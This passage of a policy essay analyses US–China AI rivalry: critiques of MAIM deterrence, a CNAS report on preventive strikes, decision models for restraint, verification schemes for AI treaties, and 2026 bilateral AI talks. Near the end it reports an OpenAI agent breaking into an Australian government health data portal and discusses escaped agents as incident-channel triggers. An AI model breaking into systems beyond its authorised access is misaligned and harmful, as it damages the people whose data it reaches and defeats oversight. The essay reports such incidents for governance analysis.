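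He thinks these doubts could produce a spiral. A state that reasons, "If they think we're close to superintelligence, they'll attack", might consider attacking first. This is the same fear of fear as in the payoff model, but the outcome is much worse because a state acting on it would attack rather than just increase its research budget.

In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They argue that this problem isn't specific to MAIM, because a superintelligence race without it would be just as hard to see into and would have no red lines or inspections. Their main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis objects that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, but they answer that most projections give it months to years. They also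 argue that red lines needn't be exact. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The reply is right that critics who list the dangers of a blind race have not shown that MAIM adds to them. But Debs and Monteiro's result suggests that it could, because the easier sabotage is, the weaker the evidence on which it looks worthwhile, and under MAIM, states are supposed to keep it easy. The power grid is also a poor precedent. It may have survived less because of vague threats than because rivals had no good reason to attack it. A destroyed grid is also visible, while a recursion would take place inside a building that looks the same from above whether or not it is happening. AI may even take over research so gradually that the laboratory itself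 can't say when it began.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different objection. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it. If the two losses are about equal, the state might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still helps, because a racing state must spend money on protection or choose less alarming methods, and one that fortifies its laboratories and refuses to talk reveals its intentions. The first point is reasonable, but the second is doubtful, because a state afraid of theft would fortify its laboratories too.

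MAIM also conflicts with the advice to protect model weights as tightly as possible. The plan discourages states from hardening AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, while Jeremie and Edouard Harris want American laboratories hardened soon. A government can't fully follow both recommendations, since many of the security measures that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs and observers.

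### What *Superpowers and AGI* says about force

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, published *Superpowers and AGI* at CNAS on 27 August 2026. Its executive summary recommends that the United States conduct "a scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The summary does not mention strikes, though news coverage soon presented the paper as a call to bomb China.

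The longer report does discuss them as options for a state that has fallen behind. In passages quoted by the press, Stokes writes that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's systems, and that cyberattacks for this purpose "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He describes attacks with missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports the passage on sabotage as something the United States "could" do. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* changes this to "should".

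But Stokes also said, at an online event on 3 September, that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. That is sensible if the alternative is deciding in a panic, and it fits the advice to settle what would count as evidence before any arrives. It would also prepare them to attack, and officials may find it easier to choose an option they have rehearsed.

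The report's case for considering force is also weaker than the headlines suggest because, as CNAS says, building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance. The country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence at an acceptable cost, and it might fail. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. It concedes that these phases might blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor observable, in which case an attack meant for the second phase could come too early or too late. The claim that a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation also seems less secure for an attack on an AGI project than for ordinary cyberattacks, since a state would probably care more about losing a project it thought could decide its future.

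Two of the other recommendations are in tension. One is that the United States should open diplomatic channels with allies and China, with AGI on the agenda. The other is that it should prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Americans accuse Beijing of planning this kind of theft, and a Chinese security official could quote the second recommendation to justify more guards at laboratories in Hangzhou.

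The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded quickly with an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which called the report "highly inflammatory" and its talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The editorial stressed that Kurt Campbell, one of CNAS's founders, later ran Asia policy in the White House, and warned that such ideas might become official policy. It also quoted Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he wanted to influence policy, though he had been describing how officials in the nuclear age learned about the weapons before making policy on them.

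A think tank's report isn't a government plan, and the editorial offers no evidence that Washington has adopted one. Still, a Chinese analyst who reads the report should raise q a little, because it shows that someone with White House experience takes preventive attack seriously. American analysts who read the editorial may in turn conclude that China will move its best AI work somewhere harder to hit.

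### Refraining while looking for evidence

Restraint here means not building the decisive capability for now. The state can still continue ordinary research, protect its model weights, repair its software and watch the rival closely. The main argument for restraint is that a state can abandon it later, whereas the state can't undo an attack and may find a race very hard to stop.

The payoff model can be used to calculate the value of searching before deciding. Suppose p is 40%, above the limit of 1/3. A state that must decide at once should race, because racing is worth 2.6 and refraining 2.4. Suppose instead that the state can first run a search with a detection probability of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

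- The search finds something 34% of the time. The probability of a secret race rises to 82%, and the state races, which is worth 2.18.
- It finds nothing 66% of the time. The probability falls to 18%, and the state refrains, which is worth 3.27.

The average with the search is 2.9, better than either choice without it. Searching remains the better choice unless the delay lowers the state's score by more than 0.75 points when the rival really is racing. A government that expects the race to last for years should nearly always search first. One that believes it has only weeks may not have time, so a government should check claims about how fast AI will advance as carefully as it checks claims about the rival.

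Supporters of restraint also dispute that one country will win outright. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes a school of foreign policy that prefers diplomacy and trade to military force. Its supporters still want the United States to lead in AI if possible, so they are not calling for a pause in development. They expect several centres of power in the coming decades, and compare AI to nuclear weapons in this respect. If they are right, coming second is unpleasant but survivable, and should score higher than the zero in the payoff table.

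An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, argues that the two governments should discuss safety at a high level because AI-enabled cyber operations, biological research and autonomous weapons could cause instability that spreads from one country to the rest. The essay also says that China has repeatedly shown it is open to such talks. A government gives up very little by being open to talks, and Anthropic says it supports them too. Baliga and Sjöström's work is a reason not to dismiss such statements, but a state racing in secret could make them just as easily.

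The best objection to restraint is that a search can miss a real programme and the mistake may be permanent. In the example, 12 of every 100 searches end with the state refraining while its rival races. Someone who thinks losing would mean permanent subjugation will want that figure much lower, or will rate the outcome well below zero. If the outcome is rated −10 and everything else is unchanged, a state that found nothing would still do better to race.

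A state can reduce this risk by keeping chips, power and trained staff ready, so that it could start its own programme soon after finding the rival's. But to the rival, a reserve of 100,000 idle chips looks much like a covert programme. The state could keep the reserve small or show the rival what the chips are doing.

Restraint is also much less useful when the rival can't see it. If the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the other state is secretly racing, and can't check, it will race, even if the other state has no programme.

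## Checks that rivals could accept

Each rival therefore needs a way to show the other that it is holding back. But a check thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets or show an enemy what to attack. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips also learns where the owner keeps its computing power and which doors are badly guarded.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain why states spend so much on arming against each other when they could negotiate the same balance of power for nothing. They think the main reason is a conflict between openness and security. A deal needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens either side's security. Suppose Beijing would not relax until it could inspect 80% of American data centres, while Washington thought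 that visits to more than half would make its networks too easy to attack. No agreement could satisfy both, even if neither wanted to race. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreement is hardest when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and when it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI meets both conditions.

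### The test ban, the germ laboratories and Iraq

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons. Each could detect the other's open-air tests from a distance. Underground tests were harder to detect because seismologists could not reliably tell small explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and by early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year. Khrushchev, who regarded inspection as a cover for spying, offered two or three.

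The United States and the Soviet Union settled for a test ban they could check from outside. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after the treaty than they had before it.

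Better instruments later helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on how to check nuclear tests. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring equipment to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion. Both sides could see exactly what the instruments revealed, and what they didn't, before relying on them. Their 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests finally took effect in 1990.

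Visits to biological sites went worse. In January 1991 the Soviet Union let British and American experts into four institutes of Biopreparat, its covert germ-weapons complex. The hosts used up time with speeches and kept some rooms closed. The visitors still saw large chambers for testing germs as aerosols, and a scientist told them that his institute was working on smallpox, so they left more suspicious than they had arrived. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. The visit reassured one member, Ken Alibek, but according to his memoir, military members of the team still wanted to report an American weapons programme.

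In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on further visits, including some to private companies. Russian experts went to plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, one of which the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs. Russia said the visits raised new suspicions, while drug companies worried about their trade secrets and later lobbied against an international inspection system. Western experts never got into Russia's military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. A fermentation tank can make vaccine or anthrax, and the chips in a data centre can run civilian or military AI, so a visitor who sees either learns little unless he also sees the records and talks to the staff.

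In Iraq, weapons inspections became a security risk for Saddam Hussein. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq hid documents and equipment, and the security forces that helped hide them also guarded Saddam. With help from Western intelligence services, inspectors began listening to those forces' communications to uncover the concealment, but the recordings could also help someone who wanted to kill him.

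In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had gone further and hidden its own listening equipment in the inspectors' monitoring system, apparently without telling the head of the mission. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing whose targets included Saddam's security forces. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. Its complaint about spies was partly true, and also convenient for a government with a record of cheating. The spying hurt the United States too, because when Curveball's stories reached Washington there were no inspectors in Iraq to check them. The UN's next inspection body employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

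### How the proposed AI checks would work

Baker and colleagues distinguish two problems raised by an agreement to limit large training runs. One is whether the declared work is what the owner says it is. The other is whether there is undeclared work, in a known data centre or at a hidden site. Researchers have proposed six main kinds of check.

| Check | What it proves | What it exposes | Does it exist yet? |
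|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and data centres | nothing alone, but it turns a false entry into a breach | the size and location of a state's computing power | states could start now |
| Tracking chips from the factory | where new chips went | who is buying, and how fast they are growing | sales records do, but a register that resists smugglers doesn't |
| Inspecting sites | that declared chips are present and stay there | the building's layout and defences | inspectors and cameras do, but rivals have not agreed to admit them |
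| Hardware that reports its use | what work a chip did, or that it could not join a large run | code and data, if the device is badly made or dishonest | partly, though not in a form that would stop a state |
| Re-running samples of work | that the declared work really took place | code, data and model weights, if anything leaks | no |
| Protected whistleblowers | any kind of violation, if someone who knows about it speaks | legitimate secrets that the same people know | the method does, but rivals have no joint programme |

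An honest declaration would be hard for either country to make. China would have to list the Nvidia chips that smugglers brought in, which amounts to a confession, so Washington would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for what the list contained. The Pentagon would worry that a full American list would show an enemy what to attack. A state could reduce this risk by handing over a digital fingerprint of each entry instead of the entry itself. Inspectors would then pick a few fingerprints, and the state would reveal only those entries and keep the rest secret. If the state had altered a revealed entry after handing over its fingerprint, the two would no longer match.

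Once a list exists, each new chip has to go on it. Chips could also help to reveal their own rough location. Scher and Thiergart describe measuring how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers around the world. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal travels from a server in Singapore to a chip and back within 5 milliseconds, the cable between them is at most 500 kilometres long, so the chip can't be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the secret digital key that identifies the chip, because a computer left in Singapore can then answer for a chip that has gone to Shanghai.

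The buyer may also suspect that a tracking device is meant for spying. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for location tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors". Nvidia denied this. A feature that also let someone abroad switch the chip off would be even harder to accept, and Baker and colleagues suggest that any such power should require the approval of several parties.

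Inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure the chips stay there. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are missing or are dummies, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Reporting hardware could help show what chips are computing, which counting them doesn't. This hardware could be a security feature inside the chip that keeps a log, a tap on the cables between chips, or a meter that measures power. Some chips can already run a program in a sealed mode that hides the data even from the machine's owner. Two states could use this mode to test a model for dangerous abilities without handing over the model or the test questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist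 a well-resourced state, and the tests themselves are still immature.

They are more hopeful about hardware that limits how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. Training across many groups takes far more bandwidth than serving customers. Suppose each group has 128 chips and can send 5 megabytes a second, enough for the answers to about 25,000 people at once. If a training run had to exchange a terabyte of updates 100,000 times, the transfers alone would take about 630 years. Google DeepMind's method of training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth would cut this to about six years, and better methods could cut it further. Still, this check reveals hardly anything, and a company might want the device anyway because it would also slow down anyone stealing model weights.

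Re-running samples is the most ambitious of the six. Yonadav Shavit set out a version of it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In outline, it would work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and registers its fingerprint.
2. The inspectors pick a stretch of the run at random.
3. The developer sends the snapshot from the start of that stretch, with the code and data, to a data centre that both states guard.
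4. The centre repeats the work. If the result matches the next registered snapshot closely enough, the declaration was true for that stretch.
5. Only a yes or a no leaves the building.

If a developer has disguised 5% of the stretches, 100 random samples have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls to 63% if it has disguised 1%. Both figures assume that the re-run would expose every false stretch, but Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool the re-run as an unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart call a jointly trusted data centre "a tall order". Each state would have to believe that the other had not hidden a transmitter in the walls, even though both would be trying to steal each other's models everywhere else.

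The matching samples also don't cover chip time that nobody declared. To account for it, inspectors would have to add up the hours that every chip was available, subtract the hours of confirmed work and estimate what the remaining hours could be used for. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about two million H100-equivalents. If checks left 5% of their time unexplained, that would equal 100,000 H100-equivalents running full-time, enough to complete the example run in 145 days.

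Whistleblowers could report any of this, including a hidden site. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, confidential programmes that let staff report violations to inspectors without revealing company secrets to the public. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 64% with 50 people and 18% with 10. A security ministry would probably see the scheme as a way for foreign states to recruit spies. A Chinese engineer would need strong guarantees before using it, because a Chinese court sentenced a former research engineer to death for selling secrets abroad.

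### Ready or discreet

Three reports examine these options in detail: Scher and Thiergart's for MIRI, the working paper by Baker and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at the University of Oxford and elsewhere. All three conclude that states could eventually check agreements about large data centres. Their shared conclusion is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reports have contributors in common. Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and Baker's, Aaron Scher worked on both the Oxford report and MIRI's, and MIRI's report cites Baker's then-unpublished work.

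Baker and colleagues sort the checks into six layers. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence work. They think any one complete layer could verify compliance by itself, and that using several would compensate if one failed. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. States will probably still be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve several hardware and software problems. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been peer reviewed.

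In MIRI's report, Scher and Thiergart are more willing to rely on physical access. They say that most of the mechanisms need years of research, though they thought one device for monitoring existing chips could be ready to install in less than two. If governments needed an agreement sooner, inspectors could substitute for much of the missing technology. The Oxford report also expresses cautious hope for checks on large data centres, but much less for checks on AI that runs on small devices, which would include many weapons.

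The checks that would expose the least are not ready, so a government in a hurry would have to accept the most intrusive kind and let its rival's inspectors walk through its data centres. Research on devices that reveal less is therefore worth funding before anyone wants a treaty, as seismology was. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and hostile testing, and an AI version of the 1988 experiment would be a sensible start. Each state could attach the same meter to an ordinary commercial data centre, let the other's engineers try to make it give false readings, and keep its military work elsewhere.

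Money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, unless states have to replace their chips. Re-running 1% of the example run would occupy 1,000 H100s for 145 days, as long as the run itself took. At the price the Shanghai importer paid for servers, those chips would cost about $33 million. Replacing two million insecure chips at the same price would cost $66 billion, so devices that fit onto existing hardware are attractive. Inspectors and cameras would presumably cost much less, but they would expose states' secrets.

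Undeclared sites remain the weakest point. A meter on a declared rack can't detect an undeclared one, so the technical checks work only if the register of chips is nearly complete. Epoch AI's median estimate is that hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are already in China, so the register would start with a large gap. It would also need the cooperation of Chinese factories that make their own chips. To find chips missing from the register, states would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement.

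### Could a state still cheat?

A sceptic can point to Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that secretly developed biological weapons in violation of a treaty. That treaty had no inspections, but even with them a state could get round an AI agreement in several ways. It could train a model on hidden chips or steal a finished one. It could also wait for better training methods, which allow a stronger model every year under the same limit on computing operations.

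A state could also obey the agreement until it was ready to break it, then expel the inspectors. With a million declared chips, it could finish the example run in about two weeks, sooner than most governments could agree on a response. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé warned that catching a violator achieves little if the injured country does nothing. Its leaders may be unwilling to admit that the agreement has failed, or its voters to pay for rearmament.

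Supporters of verification reply that checks don't need to catch everything. Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate American arms treaties, argued in the 1980s that verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Under this standard, a hidden site with 100 chips doesn't matter. Checks that force a cheating state to use small, scattered sites also slow its work, which leaves more time to expose it.

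This reply is convincing for a project that needs many years of computing, but much weaker for a single successful training run or a stolen model. It also does little about a state that openly leaves the agreement, unless the agreement makes the declared chips slow to convert to forbidden work. A bandwidth limit would help, because lifting it would require someone to remove thousands of devices while the cameras were running.

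A state might also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat refusal as a sign of a violation. Iraq is a reason to be careful with that inference, because Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even though he had got rid of his weapons stocks. They also suggest that the agreement could make refusal a breach in its own right, which is safer because the other side could then respond without claiming to know what the site contained.

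### Three checks with the same blind spot

Suppose an agreement has three checks, and each misses a violation 40% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases, so together they catch 93.6% of violations.

Suppose the checks are site inspections, power meters and re-run samples, and each misses 40% of violations overall. All three start from the list of declared sites, so none can detect a violation at an undeclared one. If b is the share of violations that none of the checks can detect, each check's miss rate for the rest is m = (0.4 − b) ÷ (1 − b). The chance that all three miss a violation is then b + (1 − b) × m³.

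| Violations in the shared blind spot | Missed by all three checks |
|---|---|
| none | 6.4% |
| 10% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 30% | 30.2% |
| 40% | 40% |

With a blind spot of 20%, the three checks miss more than three times as many violations as in the simple calculation. If that detection came in time, a state in the earlier payoff model would refrain only while it put the chance of a secret race below 70%, instead of 89%. In the bottom row, the second and third checks catch nothing that the first one misses.

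A fourth check of the same kind would lower the chance of missing a violation only from 21.3% to 20.3%. A whistleblower programme that also misses 40% of violations, but is as likely to expose a hidden site as a declared one, would lower it to 8.5%. Negotiators who can add only one more check should therefore look for one that can detect what the existing checks can't, even if it is no more accurate overall.

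More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the three checks has an independent 10% chance of giving a false alarm in a given year, an honest state will set off at least one alarm in 27% of years. Requiring two alarms before anyone acts cuts this to 2.8%, but the checks would then miss 35% of violations even with no blind spot. It would be better to let one alarm trigger a closer look and to base accusations only on what that look finds. The treaty that bans chemical weapons lets its members demand a closer look, called a challenge inspection. No member has ever done so, perhaps because the demand itself sounds like an accusation.

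### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments are talking about AI, but mainly about accidents. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that they had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The chairs were Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Within days Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports from the White House's account. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

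A working channel needs reporting rules as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. Australia had already reported such a break-in, by an OpenAI agent into a government health data portal. A warning about an escaped agent can also reveal what the agent is able to do, and Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information that passed through it.

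On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a warm meeting with no major breakthrough announced.

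The understanding about military AI comes from Bessent's television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is a much weaker commitment, because a general could approve an operation and leave every strike within it to a machine.

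It is unclear from Xi's published remarks which he meant. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says he called for AI to always remain under human control, without mentioning the armed forces. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account has no specific limits on military systems either. It also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

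TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This pledge would be among the hardest to check. Inspectors would have to see how a command system works in wartime, which armies would be very reluctant to show them. Even with that access, they couldn't easily tell a commander who weighs a machine's advice from one who approves it in two seconds.

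UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the round was still due that month, and proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether it took place.

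Neither side has publicly accepted any verification of its AI work, and the incentives to do so have recently weakened. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how customers use exported chips, Washington could replace some blanket bans, which would give China a reason to accept checks. On 16 November the Commerce Department instead tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Beijing objected. Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could build safeguards together, but he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most that the relationship allows.

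Military contacts are more regular. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to reduce the risk of dangerous encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

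The incident channel could still provide a small check. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital may notice before Washington calls. Beijing can then compare what the hospital saw with what the Americans report, and Washington can do the same when the agent is Chinese. Neither government has to let an inspector into a laboratory. A few honest reports wouldn't show that a government has no covert programme, but a false one would be a good reason to distrust its next declaration.
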